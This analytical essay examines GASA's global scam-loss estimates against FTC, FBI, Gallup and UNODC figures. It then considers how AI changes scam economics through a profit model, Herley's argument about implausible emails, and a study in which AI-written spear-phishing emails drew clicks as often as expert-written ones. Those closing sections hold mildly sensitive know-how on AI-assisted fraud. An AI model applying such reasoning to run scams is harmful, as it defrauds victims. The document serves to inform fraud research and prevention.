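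The other contradiction concerns the mean loss, which GASA used to calculate the total. Austria comes first in the chart of average losses and Japan is not in the top ten, but the summary says Japan had the highest average losses, despite one of the lowest rates of reported scams. According to a note beside the chart, GASA left out markets where too few people had lost money, which may explain Japan's absence. If so, GASA considered Japan's answers too few for a ranking but still needed them for the total, and would have scaled them up to represent more than 100 million adults.

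## Checking whether losses rose from year to year

Bloomberg's headline about AI "supercharging" the scam economy implies that losses are growing, as does the title of GASA's October 2025 press release, *Global Scams on the Rise*. A single estimate can't show growth, so the obvious test is to compare it with the estimates from other editions of GASA's survey.

| Edition | People surveyed | How GASA estimated losses | Main result |
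|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 58,329 | Extrapolated to the whole world | $1.03 trillion lost |
| 2025 | 46,000 | Added up 42 markets, after trimming the largest amounts | $442 billion lost; 23% of adults lost money |
| 2026 | 58,900 in 42 markets | New questions and stricter checks | 9% of adults lost money; no worldwide total in the public summary |

The table gives no evidence that losses rose. NTD's *$1 Trillion Lost to Scams Globally in a Year, Report Finds* (2024) quotes GASA's managing director as saying, when the 2024 edition came out, that "very little has changed" since the year before. The next total was 57% lower, and the loss rate then fell by more than half. GASA changed its method before the 2025 survey and again before the 2026 one, so concluding from these drops that scams are in steep decline is no safer than Bloomberg's reading.

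### From $1.03 trillion to $442 billion

GASA reached its 2024 estimate, announced in *International Scammers Steal Over $1 Trillion in 12 Months* (2024), by scaling survey answers up to the world's population. The 2025 total covers only the 42 markets surveyed, which have about 4.2 billion of the world's 5.8 billion adults. If adults elsewhere lost as much per head, the 2025 worldwide total would be about $610 billion. That is probably too high, because most of the missing countries are relatively poor. The narrower coverage therefore explains perhaps $170 billion of the $588 billion drop.

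GASA says it removed the largest amounts in 2025, which could explain most of the rest of the fall. If losses were as unequal as American wealth, restoring the 2% of victims with the largest losses would raise the $610 billion figure to $1 trillion. This is only an illustration, but it shows that the entire fall could have come from the change in method, with scammers taking just as much as before.

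The results for single countries also changed sharply between editions. The mean loss in the United States fell from $3,530 in the 2024 edition to $1,086.70 in 2025, which the number of countries GASA included can't explain. Losses fell from 4.2% of GDP to 2.5% in Pakistan but rose from 3.6% to 10.9% in Kenya, despite the trimming. Kenyan losses are unlikely to have tripled in a year while American victims' average losses fell by two-thirds. A change in who answered the survey is a more likely cause, because GASA introduced quotas for age, gender and region in 2025 to make its samples more representative.

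### The criticism from Commsrisk

Eric Priezkalns, a former risk director at a telecoms company, publishes Commsrisk, a website about fraud and other risks in that industry. In Commsrisk's *Global Scam Losses Fell 57%*, he accuses GASA of promoting the trillion-dollar figure everywhere and then keeping quiet when its estimate fell by more than half. He writes that GASA opened its 2024 report with the trillion-dollar figure, but that readers of the 2025 report had to turn several pages to find the new total. He also objects to Feedzai's role as co-author because the company sells fraud prevention. He concludes that people should ignore the data until someone has properly examined its flaws.

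He is right about the publicity. GASA announced the report under a headline about scams rising, although the report's total was $588 billion lower than the previous one.

But Priezkalns is wrong to write that GASA "offers no explanation" for the difference. In its methodology notes, on page 70 of the 2025 report, GASA describes the trimming, the new quotas and the switch from the whole world to 42 markets, and advises caution in comparing the results with earlier years. The explanation is still poor. GASA says that the survey "reports a different amount compared to last year", without giving the old amount or saying whether the new one is higher or lower. It also doesn't estimate how much each change mattered.

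GASA promised in the same notes to keep the new approach in future reports for consistency, but it changed the questions again a year later. It was more open about this change, publishing a note in May 2026, six months before the global results came out, that explained the new method and the reasons for it, including that victims may be too embarrassed to answer or may misremember amounts.

The May note answers the complaint about secrecy well, but it doesn't make the yearly figures comparable. For that, GASA would have needed to ask half of its 2026 sample the old questions and the other half the new ones. The difference between the two halves would have shown the effect of the new method, and any remaining change since 2025 could have been real. Without that test, Priezkalns's advice to ignore the data seems right for the trend but too strict for a single year's estimate.

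### How GASA measured losses in 2026

In 2025, GASA relied on one question about how much money people had lost in total. It now uses a series of questions, and only some respondents reach the end:

1. Respondents say whether they encountered a scam in the past 12 months.
2. Those who did see a detailed list of scam types, and can add others.
3. Those who interacted with at least one scam say whether it led to a financial loss. This includes money they sent and money that someone stole using information they had shared.
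4. Those who lost money choose a loss band, such as a range of a few hundred dollars. If the band is in the top half of losses reported in 2025, they must confirm or change it.
5. They then enter the exact amount. If it is in the top half, they get another chance to correct it.

GASA then discards answers that contradict each other, answers that people changed several times without settling on one, and exact amounts that fall outside the band the respondent chose. It also discards losses larger than a year's household income, unless the respondent reported going into debt or gave an explanation that fits a loss of that size.

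The first three questions should make the loss rate more accurate. Someone who has lost nothing must now give several wrong answers in a row to be counted as a victim, while in 2025 one wrong answer was enough. But the questions can also screen out real victims. A man who thinks of his missing parcel as a dispute with a shop will say he hasn't encountered a scam, so he will never be asked about the money.

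GASA asks people to reconsider large losses but not small ones, so the corrections will tend to lower the average. The income rule can also remove genuine losses. A pensioner may lose savings worth ten times her annual income without borrowing anything, and her answer counts only if she explains it. GASA calls the new estimate "more conservative but more reliable". It is almost certainly more conservative. It is probably also more reliable, because a few false answers could greatly distort an estimate under the old method, but GASA hasn't published a test of this.

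In the French example from GASA's note, 129 of 2,410 respondents, or 5.4%, had lost money. Scaled up to about 54 million adults, their losses come to €4.56 billion, or about $5.3 billion at GASA's exchange rate. GASA printed the wrong total, €4,654,687,678. This looks like a typing slip, because swapping the 6 and the first 5 gives €4,564,687,678, which matches the correct product almost exactly.

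Each of the 129 people adds about €35 million to the French total, on average. The result therefore depends heavily on how many people get through the early questions. If France had GASA's 2025 loss rate for Europe, 20%, and the same mean loss, the total would be about €17 billion, nearly four times as much.

### The closest estimate for 2025

For its 2026 edition, GASA interviewed people in New Zealand between 16 March and 13 April 2026. It took its exchange rates from the same four weeks, so it probably surveyed the other markets around then too. For people interviewed in those weeks, between 72% and 80% of the previous 12 months fell in 2025. The 2026 edition is therefore a much better guide to losses in 2025 than the $442 billion estimate, which mostly covers 2024. GASA released the 2026 edition almost six weeks after Bloomberg's story.

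The new total is harder to establish. GASA's summary page gives the shares of adults who interacted with a scammer (35%), lost money (9%) and told the authorities about a scam (3%), but no worldwide total for losses. Nor does the headline of *Global Scams Remain Widespread* (2026), the press release GASA issued on 19 November with the fraud-prevention company Outseer. The full report may include a total, but GASA reserves at least some of its full 2026 reports, including the American one, for members. This seems at odds with its promise in the May note that readers will be able to check and repeat its calculations.

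GASA has published totals for some places, the largest being $136.5 billion for 13 Asian markets. That estimate is based on 17,460 adults, 9% of whom had lost money. CNA's *Scam losses across Asia estimated at US$136.5b in past year* (2026) put the number in its headline next to a warning about the growing threat from AI, just as Bloomberg had paired AI with the older total. EconoTimes' *GASA Survey Estimates Thailand Scam Losses at About $1.85 Billion* (2026) gives 65.86 billion baht for Thailand alone. GASA's estimate for Denmark is 10.1 billion kroner.

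These partial totals suggest that the worldwide figure is below $442 billion. If the Asian markets lost $136.5 billion, the other 29 would need to have lost about $305 billion to match last year's total. Assuming GASA surveyed much the same places as before, that is roughly $230 for each of their 1.3 billion adults, close to the $243 per adult that GASA estimated for the United States in 2025. The new Danish estimate is higher, at more than $300 per adult, but the French one is just under $100, and the 29 markets include much poorer countries such as Nigeria and Kenya. In the United States, the loss rate has dropped from 22% to 9%, according to GASA's *State of Scams in The United States of America* (2026), although the newer rate is for "financial or data loss".

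A lower total would not mean that scammers took less money in 2025 than in 2024. The stricter questions alone could have produced it.

### Did 75% or 64% of adults encounter a scam?

GASA has published two different encounter rates for 2026. Its summary page says 75% of adults encountered a scam in the past year, but the press release's headline says "nearly two in three". The Turkish news site A24 gives the second rate as 64% in *Küresel Dolandırıcılık Raporu* (2026).

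The most likely explanation is that GASA counts encounters in two ways. In the United States, 82% of respondents had encountered a scam, and 43% had interacted with a scammer, which GASA describes as 56% of "those exposed". But 43% is 56% of about 77%, so the group GASA calls "exposed" must be smaller than the 82% who had encountered a scam, and the difference is too large to be due to rounding.

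The 2025 survey has a similar discrepancy. GASA reported that 70% of adults had encountered a scam, but it counted only 27,198 of the 46,000 respondents, or 59%, as people whom scammers had contacted. The difference is 11 percentage points, the same as between 75% and 64%. The higher rate may come from a general question about how often people see scam attempts, and the lower one from people who could give details of a particular attempt. GASA doesn't explain the difference on its summary page.

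If that is right, both rates rose by five points in a year, from 70% to 75% and from 59% to 64%. A reader who compared the 64% in the new press release with the 70% in the old report would wrongly conclude that the rate had fallen.

Some national results also point to more encounters. *More Filipinos encounter scams in 2026* (Nuval, 2026) reports that the share of adults in the Philippines who had encountered a scam rose from 77% to 84%. In Thailand, it rose from 72% to 79%. These increases are the best evidence in GASA's surveys that scams are increasing, but they concern attempts rather than losses. Attempts can grow while losses stay flat, for instance if people delete more of the messages or banks stop more of the payments.

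### New Zealand's fall from NZ$3 billion

New Zealand is the clearest case for separating the effect of the method from a real change in losses, because GASA's inputs for both years are public. GASA runs the survey there with Netsafe, an online safety charity. Netsafe reported an estimate of NZ$2.3 billion in *Digital Scams Exploit Cost-of-Living Crisis* (2024) and a "record" NZ$3 billion in *New Zealand's Scam Epidemic* (2025), which it called a 30% increase.

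In his foreword to GASA's *State of Scams in New Zealand* (2025), Netsafe's chief executive wrote that three years of research showed a "clear trend" towards more common and more costly scams. The methodology notes at the back of the report include GASA's warning about comparisons with earlier years.

The 2026 estimate was NZ$503.5 million, a sixth of the previous one. Mitchell (2026), in *New Zealanders lose NZD $503.5 million to scams*, reports that total, the mean loss and the sample size. The number of victims and the margin of error in the GASA and Netsafe report come from News Wire's *New Zealand scam losses put at $503.5 million by Netsafe* (2026), which an AI system wrote. The article's numbers therefore need checking, but they do multiply to give the published total.

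| New Zealand | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,000 | 1,180 |
| Lost money | 225 (22.5%) | 90 (7.6%) |
| Mean loss | NZ$3,351.50 | NZ$1,623.40 |
| Estimated total | NZ$3.03 billion | NZ$503.5 million |
| Encountered a scam | 82% | 83% |
| Average encounters per person | 152 | 88 |

The loss rate fell by a factor of three and the mean loss by a factor of two, so the total fell by a factor of six. One would expect both changes from GASA's new method. The opening questions screen out people who haven't lost money to a scam, which lowers the loss rate, and the checks on large amounts lower the mean.

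Outside evidence also suggests that the old loss rate was too high. Consumer NZ (2026), a consumer organisation, found that 8% of households had lost money to scammers in the past 12 months. A household counts if any member lost money, so the rate for individual adults should be about the same or lower. GASA's 7.6% fits this well, but its earlier 22.5% could be right only if the number of victims fell sharply within a year. The old total also looks large, at more than 11 times the NZ$265 million of fraud that 12 banks recorded over 12 months (Inside Government, *New report details NZ's $265 million fraud bill*, 2025). The new total is about twice the banks' figure.

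Some of the fall could still be real. The share of people who encountered a scam hardly changed, but the average number of encounters per person dropped by 42%. If New Zealanders did receive far fewer scam messages, some of them probably avoided a loss. But GASA also calculates that average from survey answers, and a few people who say they see scams several times a day can change it a lot.

The new estimate is also very imprecise, because it rests on only 90 people who lost money. GASA gives a 95% confidence interval of NZ$255.7 million to NZ$751.2 million. Publishing the interval is an improvement on the 2025 report, whose methodology notes had none. The interval's width suggests that, if GASA keeps its method and sample size, the New Zealand total will have to more than double, or fall by more than half, before anyone can be confident that the change isn't due to chance. An increase of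 30%, like the one Netsafe announced in 2025, would be far too small.

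## Comparing the estimate with other counts of scam losses

There are three main ways to count scam losses. Authorities add up the amounts that victims report to them. Researchers survey a sample of the public, as GASA did. Some analysts multiply the reported total to allow for victims who never came forward.

The United States is a good place to compare the results, because agencies and researchers there have used all three methods for 2024 or 2025. The scaled-up totals below come from the FTC and from the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026).

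| Count | Period | Method | What it covers | US losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to the FTC | 2025 | Reports | Fraud against consumers | $15.9 billion |
| Complaints to the FBI | 2025 | Reports | Internet crime, including crime against companies | $20.9 billion |
| GASA | Mostly 2024 | Survey | Scams and identity theft, without the largest amounts | $64.8 billion |
| Gallup | 2025 | Survey | The costliest scam in each household | $68 billion |
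| Consumer Federation of America | 2025 | FBI complaints, scaled up | As for the FBI | $148.2 billion |
| FTC adjusted estimate | 2024 | FTC reports, scaled up | As for the FTC | $31.3 billion to $195.9 billion |

### What people report to the FTC and the FBI

The $15.9 billion is the "record" total in the Associated Press investigation published by Fortune. It comes from the FTC, which stores consumers' reports in its Consumer Sentinel Network database. According to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), a statement to Congress, people submitted 3 million fraud reports in 2025, some directly to the FTC and others through nearly 180 other sources, including state attorneys general, companies and the FBI.

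The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about a third as many complaints as the FTC, but they reported losses of $20.9 billion. The FBI's total is higher partly because it also includes ransomware, data breaches and crimes against companies. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* puts losses from what the FBI calls "cyber-enabled fraud" at $17.7 billion. About $3 billion of that was business email compromise, in which criminals use email to divert payments, mostly from companies. The remaining $14.6 billion or so is close to the FTC's total. Adding the FBI and FTC totals would count some losses twice, because the FTC's database includes some of the FBI's complaints.

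Neither the FBI nor the FTC counts scams separately. Bagdoyan (2026), in *Consumer Protection*, explained the problem to Congress on behalf of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government. The FBI's complaint form has no box for scams, so analysts must infer the type of crime from what victims write. When GAO asked for a count of scams alone, the FBI identified about 589,000 complaints and $10.55 billion in losses for 2023. FTC officials told GAO that they have used "scam" and "fraud" interchangeably for decades. GAO wants the agencies to agree on a definition and publish a single national estimate that allows for unreported scams. The FBI has declined, arguing that this would take resources away from law enforcement.

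Most victims appear in neither total. Gallup found that 55% of scams were reported to a bank, but only 10% to the FTC and 7% to federal law enforcement. Nearly two-thirds of adults said they wouldn't know where to report a $5,000 loss. But people are more likely to report large losses, so the agencies hear about a larger share of the money than of the victims. Victims reported 3% of scams that cost less than $125 to the FTC or federal law enforcement, and 20% of those that cost $2,000 or more.

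### Why Gallup and GASA do not confirm each other

Gallup's total is within 5% of GASA's, which looks like strong support for both. Gallup also had the better sample. It surveyed 5,173 adults in January and February 2026 from a panel it recruits mainly by dialling random phone numbers. This is a probability sample, meaning every member of the population has a known chance of being picked. People without an email address answered by post, and Gallup weighted the answers by education and race as well as age and gender.

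Gallup asked whether, in 2025, a scammer had deceived anyone in the household into losing money or giving access to a financial account. It told respondents to leave out identity theft and card fraud unless someone had tricked them. About 6% of adults, or 15 million people, said they had lost money themselves.

| | GASA 2025 | Gallup |
|---|---|---|
| Share of adults who lost money | 22.3% | 5.8% |
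| Estimated victims | 59.6 million | 15.1 million |
| Mean loss | $1,086.70 | $4,371 |
| Estimated total | $64.8 billion | $68 billion |

GASA's estimate has almost four times as many victims as Gallup's, but a mean loss only a quarter as large. The totals match only because these differences cancel. Multiplying GASA's number of victims by Gallup's mean loss gives about $260 billion, while multiplying Gallup's number of victims by GASA's mean loss gives about $16 billion.

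Gallup's loss rate is much more believable than GASA's. Gallup found that 24% of Americans had lost money to a scam at any time in their adult lives, and GASA's rate for a single year is nearly as high. In an Associated Press-NORC poll that counted losses of information as well as money, three in ten Americans said they had personally lost either to scams. GASA's rate could be right only if almost everyone who had ever lost money to a scam had lost some in the past year.

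Differences in the questions explain part of the gap. GASA included identity theft, which 6% of Gallup's respondents said they had experienced in 2025. Adding all of them to Gallup's scam victims would raise its rate to 12% at most. Gallup also missed some victims by asking only about the costliest scam in each household. If a husband lost $300 and his wife lost $2,000, the survey recorded only her loss. But only 10% of respondents reported a scam against anyone in their household. When GASA introduced stricter questions in 2026, its American rate fell to 9%.

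Gallup's mean loss is less reliable. It comes from fewer than about 300 people, and a few of them probably account for much of the money. Across all the scams in the survey, including those against other household members, the mean loss was $5,578, about 11 times the median of $500. Florêncio and Herley treat a ratio of three or four as a warning. Gallup describes the total loss as "at least" $68 billion because it left out second scams in the same household. But its 95% confidence interval runs from $33 billion to $114 billion, so chance alone could have made the estimate twice as high as the true figure.

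GASA's partner Feedzai was also one of Gallup's funders, along with Meta, JPMorganChase and other companies. Their funding doesn't make Gallup's result wrong, and Gallup published enough of its method for readers to see the weaknesses.

### Scaling up for losses that nobody reported

If victims report one dollar in ten, the true total is ten times the reported losses, but the share they report is hard to determine. The FTC (2025) explained its approach, which uses two different assumptions about large losses, in an annual report to Congress on older consumers.

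The FTC took its reporting rates from a study of nine FTC law enforcement cases. The case records named each fraudulent company's customers, so the researcher could check how many had complained. On average, 2.0% had complained in cases with a mean loss below $1,000, and 6.7% in cases with a higher mean loss. The FTC then divided the losses reported in 2024 by these rates.

| Size of loss | Reported losses | Low estimate | High estimate |
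|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | ÷ 2.0% = $7.7 billion | ÷ 2.0% = $7.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | ÷ 6.7% = $11.8 billion | ÷ 6.7% = $11.8 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | ÷ 100% = $11.8 billion | ÷ 6.7% = $176 billion |
| Published total | | $31.3 billion | $195.9 billion |

(The high column adds up to slightly less than the published total because the inputs are rounded.)

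The two estimates differ only in the row for losses of $10,000 or more. Of the people who reported a loss, 13% had lost that much, but they accounted for 93% of the money. For the low estimate, the FTC assumed that every one of these victims had reported the loss, which is clearly too optimistic. For the high estimate, it assumed that one in fifteen had. None of the nine cases had a mean loss of $10,000 or more, so the FTC had no direct evidence for the reporting rate that determines most of the result. The total would be about $79 billion if 20% of these large losses were reported, and about $43 billion if 50% were.

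The FTC acknowledges this uncertainty, but citations of its estimate often omit the range. The FTC's own statement to Congress in March 2026 gave only the upper figure, saying that losses "could be as high as" $195.9 billion. The Associated Press dropped that qualification and reported that the FTC estimates real losses at close to $200 billion. The $158.3 billion that Bagdoyan quotes for 2023 is also an upper estimate.

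The Consumer Federation of America multiplied the FBI's total by 7.1, because about 14% of fraud victims in a 2017 Bureau of Justice Statistics survey had reported the crime to law enforcement. The group calls this conservative because some studies have found reporting rates of only 4% or 5%. But 14% is a share of victims, not of money lost, and larger losses are more likely to be reported, so the right multiplier for money is probably lower. On the other hand, many victims who reported the crime would have told the local police rather than the FBI, which would make the right multiplier higher. The group also applied the 7.1 multiplier to companies' losses, turning $3 billion of business email compromise into $21.6 billion, although the survey covered individuals and doesn't show that companies report one loss in seven.

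Comparing Gallup's total with the FTC's reports gives a rough check on these estimates. If Americans lost $68 billion in 2025 and reported $15.9 billion, they reported 23% of the money. That is close to the 20% of scams of $2,000 or more that Gallup's respondents said had reached federal authorities. The FTC's high estimate implies that victims reported less than 7% of the money. Gallup's reporting rates come from small groups, but they suggest a national total in the tens of billions of dollars rather than close to $200 billion. GASA's American total may therefore be about right, even though its loss rate is much too high. There is no reason to expect its totals for the other 41 markets to be as accurate.

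Surveys of this size can't rule out the higher estimates, though, because victims with very large losses are rare. Americans aged 60 and over filed 6,769 reports of losses of $100,000 or more in 2025, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026). If those were 6.7% of the true number, there would be about 101,000 such victims, or one in every 2,600 American adults. A sample the size of Gallup's would include about two of them on average, with roughly a one in seven chance of including none. GASA's trimming would probably have removed any that its survey found.

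### Growth in the American figures

Losses reported to the FTC rose by nearly 430% between 2020 and 2025. The FBI's total rose from $4.2 billion to $20.9 billion over the same period, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025*. Some complaints are in both series, so the two are not independent, but they point to a far larger increase than any in GASA's surveys.

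Part of the growth in reported losses could come from people becoming more willing to report. In 2025, losses reported to the FTC and the FBI each rose by about a quarter, while the number of reports rose by 15% and 17% respectively. About two-thirds of that year's growth therefore came from additional reports, and the rest from a higher average loss. The number of reports can rise because there are more victims or because reporting has become easier. The FTC cites two economists who studied a redesign of its reporting website and found that it substantially increased the number of reports, especially from older adults.

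The FTC's figures for people aged 60 and over can help test this explanation because they separate reports by the size of the loss.

| Loss reported | Reports in 2020 | Reports in 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 60,930 | 84,776 | 39% |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 6,965 | 19,679 | 183% |
| More than $100,000 | 1,136 | 5,125 | 351% |

Much of the rise in reports of losses over $100,000 probably reflects a real increase in such losses. A better website or more publicity should have encouraged people with small losses to report too, but reports of these large losses grew nine times as fast as reports of small ones. There were almost six times as many reports of large losses in 2025 as in 2020. If more reporting explained that entire rise, no more than 17% of these victims could have reported their losses in 2020, even if all of them reported in 2025. Inflation pushed some losses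 over $100,000, but prices rose by only about a quarter in those years.

How much of the growth in reported losses is real depends, like the total, on what share of victims report, which is unknown. If nearly all victims of large losses have always reported them, American losses are close to the FTC's low estimate, but the growth is real. If few of them report, losses are much higher, and a change in reporting could explain more of the growth.

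The adjusted estimates can't settle the question either. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026) gives the FTC's latest range for older adults as $13.5 billion to $119.5 billion for 2025, an increase of "as much as 47%". (Inland News Today gives the lower figure as $13.3 billion.) The top of that range is higher than the top of Gallup's interval for adults of all ages. Older adults' reported losses rose by only 25%, from $2.4 billion to $3 billion, and dividing them by the same reporting rates as before should have raised the estimate by a similar percentage. The difference may come from the FBI complaints, some of which the FTC used in its 2024 estimate but left out of the reported total for older adults. In any case, if the FTC keeps its reporting rates fixed, its estimate will rise when people become more willing to report, even if losses stay the same.

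The timing of the losses also matters for Bloomberg's claim about AI. Losses reported to the FTC rose from about $3 billion in 2020 to more than $6 billion in 2021 and nearly $9 billion in 2022, so they had roughly tripled before ChatGPT became available at the end of November 2022. They grew more slowly over the next three years, by about another 80%, though AI may have contributed to that growth.

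### Asia and Australia

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) has reported an even steeper increase. Fortune's *U.N. reports Southeast Asia’s criminal networks are using tech* (2026) gives UNODC's estimate of scam losses in 2025 as $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion. The estimate covers East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand, according to Koroleva's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy* (2026). This range is much narrower than the FTC's, but a range reflects only the uncertainties that the estimator chose to include.

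Tabla's *Online Scam Losses in Asia-Pacific Region up to $147 billion in 2025* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, reports that losses had "at least" tripled since 2023. UNODC (2024) had estimated losses of $18 billion to $37 billion for 2023. "At least" is too strong, because although the top of the new range is three times the top of the old one, the bottom of the new range is only 2.4 times the top of the old one.

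The earlier estimate also covered only East and Southeast Asia, but adding Australia and New Zealand can't explain much of the rise. Even the smallest gap between the two ranges is about $51 billion, or more than $1,500 per person in those two countries. Either losses in Asia grew quickly, or UNODC found losses in 2025 that it had missed in 2023. Better data could account for much of the increase.

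UNODC's estimate is also hard to reconcile with UNICRI's estimate that cyber-scam operations earn $64 billion a year worldwide. Victims in one part of the world would have lost more than those operations earned everywhere. Both estimates could be right if a lot of the money goes to smaller scammers, but Tabla describes UNODC's figure as losses to *transnational* online scams, which should overlap heavily with the scams those operations run.

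Reported losses in Australia fell by 13.1% between 2022 and 2023, according to Australian government figures that Bagdoyan cites. The government credits its new National Anti-Scam Centre for the fall. Over the same period, losses reported to the FTC rose from nearly $9 billion to more than $10 billion. Reported losses can fall because fewer victims come forward, but a new national centre that collects scam reports would more likely increase reporting. Scammers who targeted Australians in 2023 could use much the same AI tools as those who targeted Americans, so the spread of those tools did not by itself make losses rise.

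## How AI changes the cost and success of scams

AI adds to scam losses only by helping scammers with particular tasks, such as finding targets, keeping up conversations or building fake websites. It helps with some tasks far more than others, and a scam can still fail at a stage where AI makes no difference.

### From the target list to the laundered money

A scammer first has to find people. Amerhauser and Goodwin describe large sets of contact details, some with personal profiles drawn from social media, that scammers can collect themselves or buy online. The Consumer Federation of America says that data brokers also sell detailed personal information. Scammers can use AI to research one person quickly, but AI didn't create the trade in personal data. It also doesn't create the vulnerabilities that scammers exploit. Schneier (2025), in *Use of Generative AI in Scams*, quotes the primer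 *ScamGPT* on these vulnerabilities, which can be brief, such as being away on a trip, or lasting, such as insecure work.

Contacting potential victims was already cheap before AI. The Liberty Times, citing Bloomberg, reports that a mass-mailing service charges $1 to send malicious software to 10,000 email addresses. That is a hundredth of a cent per address, so AI can save scammers almost nothing on this step. But AI can improve the messages by letting scammers write fluently in languages they don't speak and send each person a different version. *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a warning from the company Human Security that AI has also made it much easier to start a phone farm, a bank of phones controlled by one operator.

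Scams that rely on conversation take much more work. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from romance-scam operations in Southeast Asia for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). Most were trafficking survivors whom the gangs had forced to work. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims or spent weeks gaining their trust. Most of this work is typing from a script, which a language model can do.

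One of these workers was Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar, where supervisors with electric batons watched him work. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he smuggled out records showing he had targeted about 50,000 people in a month. That is nearly 1,700 a day, but he chatted with only a little over 100 on a typical shift. Because he could reach far more people than he could talk to, anything that speeds up the conversations should increase the number of victims. His software, built on American AI models, sped them up partly by translating.

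The scammer may also need a fake website or identity. Websites were cheap before AI could build them. A trafficking victim in Cambodia told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of an investment site, with source code, cost a little over $200. AI makes more difference to faces and voices. Without it, a gang could hire a woman to appear on a video call as "Ella from Singapore", but it could hardly hire someone who sounded exactly like the victim's grandson. In at least three-quarters of the 34 interviews in which Gressel and colleagues asked about AI, insiders described routine use of synthetic media, such as a face swap during a short call to "prove" who they were.

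AI changes the payment stage much less. In the compounds, junior workers hand a trusting victim over to senior staff, who apply pressure and deal with doubts. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that this stage was too important to automate. The victim's bank can still question or block the transfer. Instant payments help scammers with or without AI, because the money is gone before anyone has second thoughts.

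After a scam succeeds, someone has to launder the money. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) writes that "few programs output cash". He was referring to stolen bank passwords, which are of little use to a thief without people willing to receive the money and pass it on. AI can help forge documents for opening an account, but the gang still needs accounts, wallets and people it can trust.

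### When a small loss becomes worth pursuing

One formula shows how these changes affect a scammer's income:

profit = people contacted × share who pay × mean loss − costs

AI could raise any of the first three quantities or lower the costs. Victims lose more money if a scammer persuades more people, but their losses may stay the same if the scammer only spends less on wages and so keeps more of what he takes.

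In an invented example, a scammer spends $500 to contact 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 reply and 20 eventually pay. Laundering costs 20% of the takings. Each conversation costs $20 if a paid worker handles it and $1 if an AI system does. The scammer can run either an investment scam with a mean loss of $5,000 per victim or a shopping scam with a mean loss of $500.

| Scam | Who chats | Victims lose | Costs | Profit |
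|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Paid workers | $100,000 | $40,500 | $59,500 |
| Investment | AI | $100,000 | $21,500 | $78,500 |
| Shopping | Paid workers | $10,000 | $22,500 | −$12,500 |
| Shopping | AI | $10,000 | $3,500 | $6,500 |

AI raises the profit on the investment scam by about a third, but victims lose the same amount as they would without it. The shopping scam loses money with paid workers, so without AI nobody would run it and victims would not lose any of the $10,000. AI lowers the mean loss at which the scammer breaks even from about $1,280 to $94.

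The example leaves out what the scammer does with the extra profit. If the scammer spends some of it on messages to another 100,000 people, the investment scam will also take more money from victims than before. The example assumes that an AI system persuades the same share of people as a worker does, which researchers have begun to test.

### Herley's argument about implausible emails

For years scammers sent out stories about fortunes stuck in Nigeria, which most people found laughable, even though the formula seems to favour a message that as many people as possible will believe. Herley found that 51% of the scam emails catalogued on one website named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named some other West African country. Scammers were already inventing details such as a dead general and a secret deposit box, so they could surely have named a different country.

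Herley argues that an absurd story in a scam email saves the scammer work. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence, and most people who reply to a believable email will back out before paying. An absurd email puts off nearly everyone except the few who might pay.

He puts this in terms of three quantities: the share of people who would pay (*d*), the net gain from each of them (*G*), and the cost of pursuing someone who won't pay (*C*). Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

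*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

In the shopping scam above, each conversation handled by a paid worker costs the scammer $20, and each victim who pays brings in $400 after laundering. Leaving aside the small cost of the first messages, the scammer breaks even if 5% of the people who reply end up paying, but only 2% do. If a conversation costs $1, the break-even rate falls to 0.25%, so pursuing everyone who replies is profitable.

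Herley expected a less outlandish email to bring in more replies, including more from people who would pay, but to earn less profit because scammers would waste more effort writing to people who wouldn't. When conversation is nearly free, most of that waste disappears and the believable email becomes more profitable. Herley himself noted that there is little point in restraint if an attack costs nothing.

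But his argument still applies to the stages that take a lot of staff time. Senior staff in a compound have limited time, and a victim who reaches them and then refuses to pay has wasted some of it. The gang still needs a filter, but can apply it later. A Malaysian survivor told Gressel and colleagues that workers had to find out a target's job, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations, so that the team could decide whether to continue. An AI system could ask everyone who replied these questions.

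The same change weakens a defence that Herley liked, in which volunteers lead scammers on to waste their time. He calculated that making real victims ten times rarer among the people who seem promising to a scammer could cut the number of victims the scammer finds by a factor of a thousand. The defence works only if wasted conversations use up the scammer's time or money.

Herley may also have been wrong about why the emails were so bad. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he had no data on which emails succeed. Perhaps most of the Nigerian emails came from beginners who couldn't afford anything better, and hardly any of the emails worked. If so, AI would make clumsy emails rarer by writing better ones for beginners. Herley's theory also predicts fewer clumsy emails, so their disappearance wouldn't show which explanation is right.

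### Experiments with phishing emails

Researchers have tested AI's persuasiveness mainly with phishing, in which a message tricks someone into opening a link or giving up a password. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, by telling them they would receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers divided the participants at random into four groups and recorded who clicked the link in the email.

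| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, adjusted to get past filters | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, checked by a person | 56% |

The AI system looked up each person online and wrote them an individual email for about four cents. When the researchers did the same work by hand for four people, they took about 34 minutes per email. The models they used, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now more than two years old, so current models could probably do at least as well.

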